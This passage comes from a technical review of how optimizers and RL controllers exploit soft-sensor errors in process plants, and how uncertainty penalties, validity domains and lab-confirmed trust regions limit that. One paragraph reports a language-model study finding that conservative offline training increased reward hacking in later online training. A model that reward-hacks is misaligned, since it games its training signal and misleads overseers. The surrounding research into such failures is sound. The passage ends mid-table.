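Published methods define u differently. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) follows MOPO. Each model in the ensemble predicts a standard deviation along with its forecast, and u is the largest of these. *MOBODY* (2025) trains seven models, calculates the standard deviation of their forecasts for each state variable, and uses the largest. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as disagreement between models, which reflects a lack of data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*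 (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted the penalty as random noise, lack of knowledge, or both. On a plant, penalizing noise would push the policy away from conditions that are noisy but thoroughly sampled, where the average estimate may be excellent.

Penalties remain difficult to tune. The chemotherapy study reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records contain it, although in theory good uncertainty estimates and a suitable λ should lead only to safe improvements. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) attributes poor results with penalties to inaccurate uncertainty estimates. It treats the process model as a random variable and includes the effect of the model's uncertainty on long-term reward in the training objective.

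Other methods change where the penalty applies or how strong it is. MOReL, from the same year as MOPO, ends a simulated run when the models disagree strongly, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that its pessimistic process model can be combined with MOPO's penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deducts a multiple of u within a region classed as safe. Its theoretical analysis deducts the largest possible total reward outside that region. In training, it instead ends any simulated run that leaves the region.

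*UNIQ* (2026) does not learn a process model. It subtracts a multiple of σ from the predicted long-term value instead of from each reward, and uses conformal prediction to calibrate the deduction. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies with different degrees of caution instead of choosing a single λ. It then selects among them according to the current state while training continues on the real system. On a plant, the choice of caution would depend on live rewards. If those rewards still came from the soft sensor, a policy that exploits the sensor's errors could look like the best of the set.

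A language-model study gives some reason to worry about that stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training increased reward hacking, the language-model counterpart of exploitation, once training continued online. The offline training was conservative in that it kept the model close to a reference model rather than penalizing σ, so the result is only indirect evidence about uncertainty penalties.

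### Reliance and similarity indices in chip factories

Chip factories have used uncertainty differently, by making the controller react less to doubtful estimates. Cheng, Kao and Wu (2014) patented such a run-to-run controller in *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*. Their example is chemical mechanical polishing, which grinds a wafer's surface film down to a target thickness.

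After each wafer, the controller compares the amount removed, y, with the amount A·u that it expected from the polishing time u and the removal rate A. It then updates its estimate of the offset η:

new η = α(y − A·u) + (1 − α) × old η.

The next polishing time corrects for this offset. The gain α determines how much weight the latest wafer gets. Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.35 when they have a real measurement, and reduce it according to two indices when virtual metrology replaces the measurement.

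The reliance index compares two different models, such as a neural network and a multiple regression, fitted to the same records. Each prediction becomes the centre of a normal curve with the same standard deviation as the historical measurements. The index is the area where the two curves overlap. If the predictions differ by d standard deviations, the index is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Equal predictions give 1, and a difference of 0.77 standard deviations gives 0.70, the lowest value the simulation accepts.

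The global similarity index measures how far a wafer's process readings are from the historical average. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of readings, and it accounts for the usual correlations between readings. The patent recommends a threshold of two to three times the largest value in the historical data, and the simulation uses 9. If the reliance index is too low or the similarity index is too high, α becomes zero and the controller does not use the estimate. Otherwise α is 0.35 times the reliance index R, or in some versions 0.35 × (1 − R).

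Cheng and colleagues compared five schemes over a simulated maintenance cycle of 600 wafers, with five random seeds. The target thickness was 2,800 ± 150 ångströms, and the virtual-metrology schemes received a real measurement for one wafer in 25. For six of the wafers, they increased the random variation in slurry speed to cause bad estimates. The process capability index, Cpk, is the distance from the average thickness to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations, so higher is better.

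| Scheme | Mean Cpk, five seeds | Cpk, first seed | Mean thickness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real measurement of every wafer | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.80% |
| Virtual metrology, reliability ignored | 1.65 | 1.31 | 0.87% |
| Gain multiplied by R | 1.72 | 1.49 | 0.84% |
| Gain multiplied by 1 − R | 1.80 | 1.38 | 0.83% |
| R for the first 25 wafers, then 1 − R | 1.78 | 1.55 | 0.82% |

The scheme that ignored reliability did worst, with the lowest Cpk for four of the five seeds and a tie for lowest for the fifth. The average difference is modest, since a drop from 1.80 to 1.65 means about 9% more spread in thickness for a centred process. A single bad estimate had a more visible effect. At wafer 50, the virtual measurement was too high, and the scheme without a reliability check made the next wafer too thin. The journal version, *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (Kao,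 Cheng and colleagues, 2013), makes the same point that acting on an unreliable estimate may be worse than using no virtual metrology.

The results for 1 − R are harder to interpret. Because the scheme rejects any R below 0.7, its gain is at most 0.105, and it falls to zero when the two models agree perfectly. Among accepted wafers, the most reliable estimates therefore count least. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that the gain should be small when the process is stable. The good average may come from a low gain that smooths out noise, not from trusting reliable estimates more. The simulation includes no scheme with a constant low gain, which would have separated the two explanations. With the first seed, the low gain corrected the initial offset too slowly, and the mean thickness error over the first 25 wafers was 2.52%, compared with 1.35% for the scheme that ignored reliability.

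In *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-Enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Wan and McLoone (2018) replaced the two models with a single Gaussian process, using its mean as the virtual measurement and its variance to adjust the gain. In a polishing case study, this controlled the process better than versions that ignored reliability. Han later used a Gaussian process, updated during polishing, to decide which wafers most needed a real measurement. On a public data set, the method followed drifts and sudden shifts with fewer measurements.

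These feedback controllers steer towards a fixed target and do not search for the best-looking conditions. In the 600-wafer simulation, the experimenters added the disturbances that caused the bad estimates. The studies therefore show that unreliable estimates do harm and that a reliability check can reduce that harm, but they do not test the check against an optimizer that searches for errors. Such an optimizer could settle on conditions where both models are wrong in the same direction, and the reliance index would be high there.

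### Errors that leave σ small

The distillation example has this kind of error. Suppose a neural network and a regression both estimate impurity from the tray temperature alone. After a pressure increase of 1 bar, both estimate 1.4% instead of the true 2.0%, so the reliance index is 1. A Gaussian process that uses only temperature gives the same σ as it would after a real improvement, because σ depends on the temperature, which is the same in both cases. If the records contain many hours at that temperature, σ is small, and no λ makes the optimizer choose extra steam over extra pressure.

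Adding the pressure reading helps even if the records are too uniform to determine its effect. In the earlier regression with 1,100 laboratory values, the standard error of the pressure coefficient was 0.3, so an increase of 1 bar adds about 0.3 points to σ. If the fitted coefficient is 0.3 instead of the correct 0.6, the estimate after the increase is 1.7%. With λ = 2, the penalized impurity is 1.7 + 0.6, or 2.3%. Leaving the plant unchanged gives 2.0%, so the optimizer rejects the move. The similarity index rises even more sharply. The standard deviation of the pressure in the records was only 0.01 bar, so an increase of 1 bar is 100 standard deviations and the index is about 5,000, far above a threshold of 9.

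A Gaussian process with pressure as an input may still underestimate the uncertainty when pressure changes. The software often fits a separate length scale for each input, and records with almost constant pressure provide little information about the right length scale for pressure. If the fitted length scale is very long, a change of 1 bar is small relative to it, and σ hardly grows.

σ can also be small because the model's form does not suit the process. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common methods attribute this kind of systematic error to noise in the data and therefore understate the uncertainty about the model itself. In the reactor example, suppose the team fits a straight line to 1,100 laboratory values spread evenly between 40 and 60 °C, each with a random error of 1 point. The curvature that the line misses raises the apparent noise only from 1.00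 to 1.16 points. At 100 °C the line estimates an impossible yield of 111%, with a standard error of about 0.3 points for the fitted line. The true yield is 62%, so the error is about 160 times the stated uncertainty. More data would reduce the standard error further, and an ensemble of straight lines would give almost identical estimates.

### Calibration tests

Calibration means that stated uncertainty matches actual error, so that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (Ma, Le Ny and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration on two soft sensors. One estimates phenylacetic acid in a simulated penicillin fermentation from Raman spectra, which record how the broth scatters laser light. The other estimates residual carbon monoxide in a real ammonia plant from 26 process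 readings.

The table gives the average and largest differences, in percentage points, between the stated and actual coverage of intervals of many widths. Each method used 64 sampled models.

| Method | Penicillin: average | Penicillin: largest | Ammonia: average | Ammonia: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 6.5 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Dropout (randomly disabling parts of one network) | 14.2 | 25.4 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
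| Variational inference (a separate normal distribution for each weight) | 4.9 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| Langevin sampling (noisy training steps used as samples) | 20.4 | 36.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Langevin sampling had the largest differences on the penicillin sensor and the smallest on the ammonia sensor, so good calibration on one soft sensor is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Enlarging the ensemble on the ammonia data barely changed its average difference, which was 2.1 points with 4 networks and 2.3 with 128. Extra members average out the randomness of training but do not remove errors that all members share.

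The penicillin test is especially relevant to control because its training batches ran under manual or open-loop operation, while a controller based on a simple linear soft sensor ran the test batches. Ma and colleagues' method, which learns to draw plausible model parameters, had the smallest average difference there, 4.3 points. But the penicillin controller was not searching for errors, and the ammonia test used the last fifth of ordinary plant records, so neither test shows how σ behaves under an optimizer.

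Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods further from the training data, comparing random held-out points with points from new conditions in seven engineering data sets. For example, they trained a power-plant model on the cooler three quarters of the recorded hours and used it to estimate output in the hottest quarter. On random held-out points, the 95% intervals from conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of true values in every data set. Under new conditions, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval, and no method was reliably better than the others.

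The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from tree-based models stopped widening at the edge of the training data. Gaussian process intervals sometimes covered every true value, but only when they were twice as wide as the whole range of the quality variable, which made them almost useless to an optimizer. Ensembles gave larger σ where their errors were larger. This pattern supports *UNIQ*, which calls ensemble disagreement a reliable proxy for uncertainty in regions without data, but a penalty also requires σ to be the right size, and the ensembles' values were too small.

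If the errors were normal and averaged zero, coverage of 75% would mean that σ was too small by a factor of about 1.7, and coverage of 40% by a factor of about 3.7. The effect on λ is larger than these factors suggest. In the two-region example, if the estimator gives a σ of 0.5 in the poorly sampled region instead of the correct value of 1, the λ needed to avoid that region rises from 2.25 to 6. If it gives 0.2, the same as in the well-sampled region, no λ is large enough. Training with the penalty favors policies that reach such places, because a high estimate with a wrongly small σ earns the best score.

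Tuning on existing records does not solve this problem. Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings using only training data, as a plant would have to. Improvements on held-out training data were almost uncorrelated with improvements under new conditions (0.04). Changing only the Gaussian process's similarity measure raised or lowered coverage under new conditions by up to 47 percentage points.

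One method in the benchmark gives more weight to held-out errors from conditions similar to the new one, and returns an infinite interval when too few are similar. It did so for 98% of the points in the five data sets that required extrapolation, which would effectively prevent an optimizer from leaving the data. The method offers less protection when the readings look familiar but their relation to the quality variable has changed. Lawal and colleagues included such a case, a low-cost carbon monoxide sensor on an Italian road that was calibrated before December and then used through the winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range on any single input, so the method has no basis for returning an infinite interval, just as a temperature-only estimator has no basis for reporting a larger σ after a change in pressure.

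## Keeping the optimizer within the range of the training data

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of unfamiliar operating conditions, but a high enough estimate can still outweigh the penalty. A team can instead forbid those conditions by restricting the optimizer to the validity domain, the region that the training data cover well enough for engineers to rely on the estimate. Shi and colleagues call this domain a trust region, although in optimization that term more often means a limit on the size of a single move.

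The easiest domain to set up is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) observe in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that the vast majority of earlier work uses boxes, although data from industrial plants usually do not fill them. If two variables rise and fall together, two corners of their box contain no data, but a point in either corner is still within both variables' limits.

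Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wines from chemical measurements, then had a solver find the measurements with the highest predicted score. Acid lowers pH, so the recorded wines with high acidity mostly have low pH, but the solver's best wine had both high acidity and high pH. Such a wine may be impossible to make, and its predicted score would be unreliable anyway because the training data contained nothing similar. When they added a validity domain, the solver chose a wine close to the recorded ones.

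An optimizer that treats a soft sensor's inputs as freely adjustable can recommend combinations of readings that no plant could produce. Other combinations absent from the training data are physically reachable, and there the soft sensor's error can lead to a real loss of quality.

The limits on each variable form a box, and more of that box lies outside the data as the number of variables grows, even if the variables are uncorrelated. Suppose the records fill a round region that just touches every limit. This region takes up 79% of the box with two variables, 16% with five, and only 0.25% with ten.

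### Hulls, ellipsoids and planes

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. A point x belongs to it if x is a weighted average of the records xⱼ:

x = Σ wⱼxⱼ, with all wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1.

In two dimensions, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data. It excludes the empty corners of the box, but it includes any hole in the middle of the data and any gap between clusters. A single outlier can also stretch it across a large empty area.

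The Mahalanobis distance takes account of correlations and measures how far a point is from the average of the records:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)) ≤ c.

Here μ is the average, C is the covariance matrix of the records and c is the limit the team chooses. The domain is an ellipsoid. Suppose acidity and pH, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of −0.9. A wine with acidity +2 and pH −2 has a distance of 2.1, and a wine with acidity +2 and pH +2 has a distance of 8.9. A limit of 2.45, which includes 95% of the records if they are normally distributed, accepts the first wine and rejects the second.

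Plants often have dozens of correlated readings, which makes C hard to invert reliably. Principal component analysis replaces the readings with a few weighted sums, called components, that retain most of the variation. If tₐ is the value of component a and sₐ² is its variance in the records, Hotelling's T² is

T² = Σ tₐ²/sₐ².

With all components retained, T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. With fewer, it measures distance only along the retained components, and a second statistic has to cover the rest. Let z contain the standardized readings and P the weights of the retained components. The reconstruction of z from those components is PPᵀz, and the squared residual distance is

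‖z − PPᵀz‖².

In the wine example, suppose the team retains one component, which is high for acidic wines with low pH. The impossible wine, with +2 on both measurements, has a component value of zero, so its T² is also zero and it looks average. But its residual is 8, compared with an average of 0.1 in the records. A wine with acidity +5 and pH −5 has a residual of zero but a T² of 26. A team therefore needs both limits, which together define an ellipsoid on a flat surface through the data, with a small allowed distance from that surface.

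A soft sensor based on partial least squares already calculates weighted sums of its inputs, so the same model gives both T² and the residual. However, the method sets those sums by their relation to quality, so they may reconstruct the inputs less completely than principal components do and leave larger residuals for ordinary records.

John MacGregor, who worked on the 1994 distillation study of estimators for control loops, and his colleagues at McMaster University did much to bring these two limits into use in process plants. From the early 1990s, the group used T² and residuals to detect abnormal operation. Later it worked backwards from a desired product to suitable operating conditions, using past data to limit how far those conditions could go. A fitted relation between correlated readings describes the plant only while the correlations hold, and a large residual suggests that they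 no longer do.

Mistry and colleagues (2021) adapted the residual to optimization over learned models. They added a multiple of it to the quantity that the solver minimizes, which turns the limit into a penalty. Shi and colleagues tried both the limit and the penalty and found very similar results.

### Curved, hollow and divided regions

A plant that makes two grades of product leaves two clusters of records with little in between. A single ellipsoid around both includes the gap. Nearest-neighbour limits avoid this by requiring every new point to be close to actual records:

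(1/K) Σ D₍ₖ₎(x) ≤ c,

where D₍ₖ₎ is the distance to the k-th nearest record. With K = 1, the domain consists of small regions around the individual records, and these can join into any shape. The drawback is size, because the optimization problem grows with the number of records. Shi and colleagues kept it manageable by using only the 10% of records with the best measured outcomes. This also narrows the domain to the neighbourhood of past successes, some of which owe their place to favourable measurement errors.

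A one-class support vector machine draws its boundary using only some of the records, called support vectors, which lie on or outside the boundary. The condition is

Σ αⱼ exp(−β‖x − xⱼ‖²) ≥ ρ,

where the training procedure sets the weights αⱼ and the threshold ρ. Each support vector contributes a bump that fades with distance, and the domain is wherever the bumps add up to at least ρ. The region can be curved, hollow or divided. If β is large, the bumps are narrow and the domain can break into islands around a few records. If β is small, the boundary becomes smooth and may cover real gaps. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that choosing this setting automatically is difficult. Another setting caps the share of records that the boundary may leave outside, so a few outliers need not enlarge the domain as they enlarge a hull.

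Isolation forests use random cuts. Each tree picks a variable at random, divides the data at a random value and repeats this within each part. A record in a dense region needs many cuts before it is alone, whereas an unusual one needs only a few. Shi and colleagues accept a point x only if

depthₜ(x) > d for every tree t,

where the depth is the number of cuts leading to the part that contains x. The domain is a collection of boxes, which can follow a curve or a diagonal band in steps. Requiring every tree to agree is strict, since isolation forests usually average the depth over all trees.

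### Looking for holes before choosing a limit

A hull is simpler to optimize over than a one-class support vector machine, and it may be enough if the data have no holes or gaps. Nobody can see holes in data with 20 variables, so Schweidtmann and colleagues search for them with persistent homology, a method from topology. The software draws a small ball around every record and gradually enlarges the balls. As they overlap, separate groups merge, and rings of balls can enclose a hole, which later fills up. Real holes and gaps between clusters persist over a long range of ball sizes, while random irregularities soon vanish. The procedure uses the support vector machine if the software finds a real hole or gap, and a hull if it finds neither.

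They tried both kinds of limit on eight two-dimensional data sets with different shapes. On each, a small neural network learned a version of the Peaks function, and a solver then minimized the network's prediction within the limit. The table gives the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value at the point the solver chose.

| Shape of the data | What the search finds | Gap with hull | Gap with support vector machine |
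|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | nothing | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | two clusters | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | nothing | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | two clusters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | nothing | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the banana-shaped data, the solver returned a point inside the bend, a region that the convex hull includes but that contains no data. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value is about 3.3. In the first box, a few noisy outliers had extended the hull into sparsely sampled regions.

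The search for holes finds none in either of these data sets, so the procedure would choose the hull for both, including the one with the largest gap of all. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that persistent homology cannot in general tell a convex shape from a bent one, so the search can only rule a hull out. In this small test, using the support vector machine every time would have been better, since its gap was never more than 0.01 above the hull's.

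They also applied the method to two real soft sensors from a sulfur recovery unit at a refinery in Priolo, Italy. The unit burns acid gases with air and converts most of their sulfur compounds to sulfur. It works best when the remaining gas contains hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide in a ratio of two to one. Two neural networks estimate the concentrations of these two gases from 20 inputs, which are five gas and air flows measured at four different times. The search found several holes and a separate cluster in the roughly 9,000 training records, so the procedure selected the support vector machine.

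The optimizer then chose one air flow for a single moment picked from the records. The calculation took 0.33 seconds, which is fast enough for control, and brought the estimated imbalance between the two gases to 0.000013 on the scaled data. The recommended flow was 0.266 on a scale where the flow five time steps earlier had been 0.174. No one tried this flow on the plant, and the researchers had no physical model to check it with, so the near-perfect balance is only the soft sensors' estimate. As on Mejdell and Skogestad's pilot column, the true composition may be off target even when the estimate is exactly on it.

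### A comparison on seven test functions

Shi and colleagues compared six types of limit using the seven functions for which unconstrained solvers had often chosen points far worse than the best recorded ones. The data sets and learned models make 210 cases. In the table, the excess is the true value at the chosen point minus the function's true minimum.

| Limit | Reduction in excess | Reduction in gap | Cases better / worse than with no limit |
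|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% | 194 / 15 |
| Support vector machine, approximate solver | 64.3% | 75.1% | 177 / 26 |
| Support vector machine, exact solver | 62.1% | 75.2% | 172 / 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.2% | 62.5% | 173 / 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% | 159 / 36 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% | 146 / 36 |
| Principal-component residual | 21.3% | 23.3% | 95 / 74 |

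Improving on an unconstrained solver is a low standard, because a plant could return to its best recorded operating point instead. The average true values for the neural networks, where lower is better, allow a comparison with that point.

| Limit | Powell (4 inputs) | Quintic (5) | Qing (8) | Rastrigin (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,026 | 5,069 | 2,226 | 238 |
| Isolation forest | 107 | 81 | 48 | 121 |
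| Nearest neighbour | 624 | 126 | 101 | 85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1,137 | 401 | 138 | 124 |
| Convex hull | 1,015 | 231 | 132 | 102 |
| Principal-component residual | 3,717 | 5,723 | 2,019 | 211 |
| Best recorded point | 110 | 236 | 54 | 63 |

With the isolation forest, the solver beat the best recorded point on the first three of these functions, though only narrowly on Powell and Qing. On Rastrigin, which has many local minima, none of the limits achieved this. The average result beat the best recorded point in 3 of the 21 combinations of function and model without a limit, and in 12 with the isolation forest. Only one of those 12 used linear regression. The linear models explained almost none of the variation in these functions, and keeping the solver near the data cannot make up for that.

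The residual limit probably did badly because Shi and colleagues used it without a limit on T². They retained all components except one and allowed practically no residual, which confined the solver to a flat surface through the middle of the data but let it move along that surface as far as the box permitted. They also generated the inputs with random correlations, whereas readings in a plant often follow a few underlying causes and suit this method better.

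The ranking of the other limits is less certain than it appears from the figures. In most of these tests, the true minimum was at the centre of the data, so any limit that pulled the solver towards the centre also pulled it towards the right answer. The isolation forest's strict rule may have performed best partly because it was the tightest. Each method had its own setting for tightness, and the comparison did not equalize tightness across methods, for example by making every domain contain the same share of the records.

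A second set of tests removed the records around the minimum, leaving a hole in the data. The isolation forest again had the best average true value in 14 of 21 combinations. But the hole was surrounded by data, whereas a plant's best untried conditions may well lie outside the range of its data.

The methods also differ in computing time. On Powell, most runs with the isolation forest, nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance, hull or residual finished within two seconds. With linear regression and the support vector machine, the exact solver used nearly all of its one-hour limit in all ten runs and proved that it had found the best point in only two. On Rastrigin with random forests, it found no permissible point in four of ten runs.

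That slowness may come more from how the problem is formulated than from the support vector machine itself. In the usual formulation, the solver treats every distance to a support vector, and every bump, as an extra unknown. Schweidtmann and colleagues substituted these away so that the solver searched only over the two operating variables. On their eight data sets, the time fell from between 140 and more than 1,000 seconds to between 0.19 and 0.75 seconds. Hulls took about 0.1 seconds or less. The saving may be different in a search over more variables.

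### HOFLON: an autoencoder as the domain

Start-ups and changes of product grade are difficult to automate because the plant passes through many conditions in a few hours. HOFLON, a controller from 2025, learns from records of such transitions and uses a validity domain while it chooses each move. At every step it solves

maximize Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a′‖²,

where Q is the critic, s is the state of the plant, a is the next move and a′ is the previous one. The last term discourages abrupt moves. The middle term, φ, is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the state and the move into a few numbers and then tries to restore them. An autoencoder trained on past transitions restores familiar combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones usually less well.

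The reconstruction error corresponds to the principal-component residual, except that the surface through the data may be curved. HOFLON's formula has no separate term corresponding to T², so it does not directly limit how far the plant moves along that surface.

Because φ enters as a penalty, a high predicted reward can outweigh it. In the reactor example, the records end at 60 °C, and the ReLU network's estimate rises by 0.4 points per degree beyond that. Suppose the penalty is λ₁ times the square of the distance from 60 °C. If λ₁ is 0.02, the optimizer stops at 70 °C, which is the true optimum. If λ₁ is 0.005, it goes to 100 °C, where the true yield is 62%. The team cannot determine from the records which value is right. A hard limit at 60 °C gives a yield of 78% regardless of the estimate beyond it.

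HOFLON was tested in simulation on two plants. The first is a polymerization reactor that starts up from zero polymer and has to reach 100 kg/m³ while its temperature stays near 350 K. The controller sets the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes. The second is a paper machine that switches from paper of 64 g/m² with 7% ash to 102 g/m² with 17% ash, while moisture should stay at 9%. The controller sets two flows, the steam pressure and the machine speed. For each plant, the records contain 100 transitions under conventional controllers with randomly varied settings.

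The comparison method, implicit Q-learning, trains a policy to imitate recorded moves and gives more weight to those with better predicted results. The policy therefore stays close to past practice. The figures are average tracking errors on scaled variables over 100 simulated transitions, so lower is better.

| Plant and variable | Recorded controllers | Implicit Q-learning | HOFLON |
|---|---|---|---|
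| Reactor: polymer concentration | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.187 |
| Reactor: temperature | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Paper: weight | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Paper: ash | 0.378 | 0.380 | 0.338 |
| Paper: moisture | 0.253 | 0.300 | 0.194 |

HOFLON tracked four of the five variables best, but its error in paper weight was 39% larger than the recorded controllers' error. The developers attribute the larger error to how the objective balances the three paper properties.

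They also report that HOFLON's average reward exceeded the best recorded transition on both plants. The averages are 13,044 for HOFLON, 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the recorded controllers. These averages and their standard deviations are identical for the two plants, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. The claim is also hard to check from these figures. The recorded rewards have a standard deviation of 1,561. If they were normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 14,050, above HOFLON's average. The claim can still be true if the recorded rewards cluster just below an upper limit.

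HOFLON's learned score is its critic, not a soft sensor. The simulations supplied the quality values behind the rewards, and the autoencoder's penalty protects against the critic's overestimates for unfamiliar moves. If a soft sensor had supplied those values, its errors would already be in the recorded rewards. The critic would learn from those rewards as if they were correct, and the autoencoder would raise no penalty because the conditions are in the records.

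### Errors inside the domain and improvements outside it

A validity domain reduces the winner's curse but doesn't remove it. In the earlier two-region example, restricting the search to the well-sampled region reduces the average false gain from 2.25 to 0.45. In the benchmark results for the Powell function, the isolation forest reduced the neural networks' average gap from 11,487 to 284, but the average true value at the chosen points was only 107. The function is never negative, so many of the networks were probably still predicting impossible negative values inside the domain.

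Some errors are as large in the middle of the data as at the edge. If operators added steam whenever the feed was dirty, an estimator trained on their records can have the wrong sign for the effect of steam. It then misjudges every cut in steam, including small cuts to flows that appear in the records thousands of times. If the dirt is not measured, the only limit on steam flow that prevents this is to hold the flow constant.

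The domain also excludes real improvements. In the reactor example, a limit at 60 °C gives a yield two points below the true optimum. This is still better than the ReLU network's recommendation, which falls 18 points short. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on the Peaks function after removing the records around its minimum. With random forests, the solver reached an average true value of −2.39 without a limit and only −1.92 with the isolation forest, although the true minimum was −6.55.

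Limiting the optimizer to the range of the training data is most restrictive in a well-controlled plant, because the plant's records cover a narrow range of conditions. If pressure had a standard deviation of only 0.01 bar, a limit of three standard deviations would permit a change of 0.03 bar in either direction. The optimizer could not do much harm by adjusting pressure that little, but it could not improve the process much either.

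A team can extend the optimizer's domain slightly beyond the data. At 62 °C, the network in the reactor example estimates a yield of 78.8%, and the true yield is 78.7%. At 80 °C, it estimates 86%, but the true yield is 78%. The error here grows with the square of the distance from the data, so a short extension is much safer than a long one, provided a laboratory measurement confirms each extension before the next.

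### Variables that the estimator does not use

The distillation example shows a different weakness. Its soft sensor uses only the tray temperature, so a team might define the domain by that variable alone. Every method described above would then accept the pressure increase of 1 bar, because the resulting temperature also appears in the records from times when operators added steam.

The domain therefore has to include variables that the estimator does not use, starting with everything the optimizer can change. If it includes pressure, with a limit of three standard deviations, the optimizer can raise the pressure by at most 0.03 bar. This warms the tray by 0.09 °C and lowers the estimated impurity by 0.018 points, compared with 0.6 points for the full move, although the actual impurity does not improve. The soft sensor is no more accurate, but the optimizer can exploit only 3% of the error.

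Correlations can help even if the plant has no pressure gauge. In the records, a tray 3 °C warmer than usual went with about two extra tonnes of steam per hour. Suppose the temperature at any given steam flow varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. After the pressure move, the tray is 3 °C warmer with no extra steam, which is six standard deviations from the recorded relation. A Mahalanobis or residual limit over temperature and steam flow would reject this combination, but a box would accept it, as with the impossible wine.

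Readings from a single moment do not show how fast the process is changing. While the pressure is falling, the pressure-compensated estimator reads too low, even though the temperature and pressure may each have ordinary values. A domain that also covers recent changes, or readings from several earlier times like those the sulfur sensors use, can exclude a pressure drop faster than any in the records.

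Each additional variable with limits excludes more of ordinary operation. If a team limits 20 independent variables to the central 99% of their records, only 82% of ordinary operation satisfies all the limits. Irrelevant variables tighten the domain without making the estimate safer, so the useful ones to add are those that could affect the quality or the readings.

The team fitted the estimator only to readings paired with laboratory values, after discarding outliers. A domain drawn around all the readings would therefore include those outliers, as well as conditions in which nobody measured quality.

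No choice of records or limits covers a variable that the plant does not measure. If a new feedstock contains a component that changes the boiling temperature, the estimate can be wrong even when the temperature, pressure and steam flow all stay within the domain.

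## Confirming small steps with laboratory measurements

A laboratory measurement can reveal an estimator error even when the cause is a variable that the plant does not record. An optimizer can therefore make one limited move at a time and keep it only if a laboratory measurement confirms the improvement. The limit on each move defines a trust region around the plant's current operating point. This region moves with the operating point, whereas a validity domain is fixed by the training data.

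### The trust-region algorithm

del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, use such an algorithm on simulated chemical plants. Adapted to a soft sensor, one round has six steps:

1. The optimizer proposes the move with the best estimated result among all moves no longer than a radius Δ.
2. The operators make the move and wait for the plant to settle.
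3. The laboratory measures the quality variable.
4. The software divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. For a quality variable that should be low, the ratio is ρ = (y_old − y_new)/(ŷ_old − ŷ_new).
5. If ρ is below 0.2, the operators return the plant to the old operating point and Δ shrinks by 20%. Otherwise they keep the new point, and Δ grows by 20% if ρ is above 0.8 and the move used the full radius.
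6. The software adds the measurement to the model's data, even if the operators reversed the move.

In the distillation example, suppose the radius allows a pressure increase of 1 bar. The soft sensor predicts that the impurity will fall from 2.0% to 1.4%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. The laboratory finds 2.0% both before and after the move, so ρ is zero. The operators lower the pressure again, and the radius falls to 0.8 bar.

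The actual improvement has to be measured in the laboratory. If the team used the soft sensor for both the actual and the predicted improvement, ρ would be 1, the operators would keep the move and the radius would grow.

The ratio test prevents the plant from keeping the useless move, but it does not correct the soft sensor. If the soft sensor stays the same, the optimizer next proposes a pressure increase of 0.8 bar, with a predicted gain of 0.48 points and again no actual gain. After ten rejections, it still proposes an increase of 0.11 bar. The optimizer does not try extra steam, which would have worked, as long as raising the pressure looks cheaper.

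Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, compared two uses of a learned model on 117 mathematical test problems. Without a learned model, the basic method solved 67 problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a neural network proposed extra moves and each had to be confirmed on the true function, but only 65 when the network replaced the slopes the method relied on. Confirmed proposals did not help a stronger trust-region solver, which solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the network.

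They also found that a network fitted to the points along an optimizer's path was reliable only within a limited distance, and that some error remained even at very short distances. Error also remains at short distances in the distillation example, because the whole predicted gain from pressure is false at any step size.

### Why a bias update does not stop the pressure from rising

Many plants would respond to the laboratory result with a bias update. As the reinforcement learning example showed, the next bar of pressure then looks just as good as the first. If no ratio test reverses the moves, the optimizer repeats them until the pressure reaches a limit:

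| Pressure above normal | Estimate before the laboratory result | Laboratory value | Total bias after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
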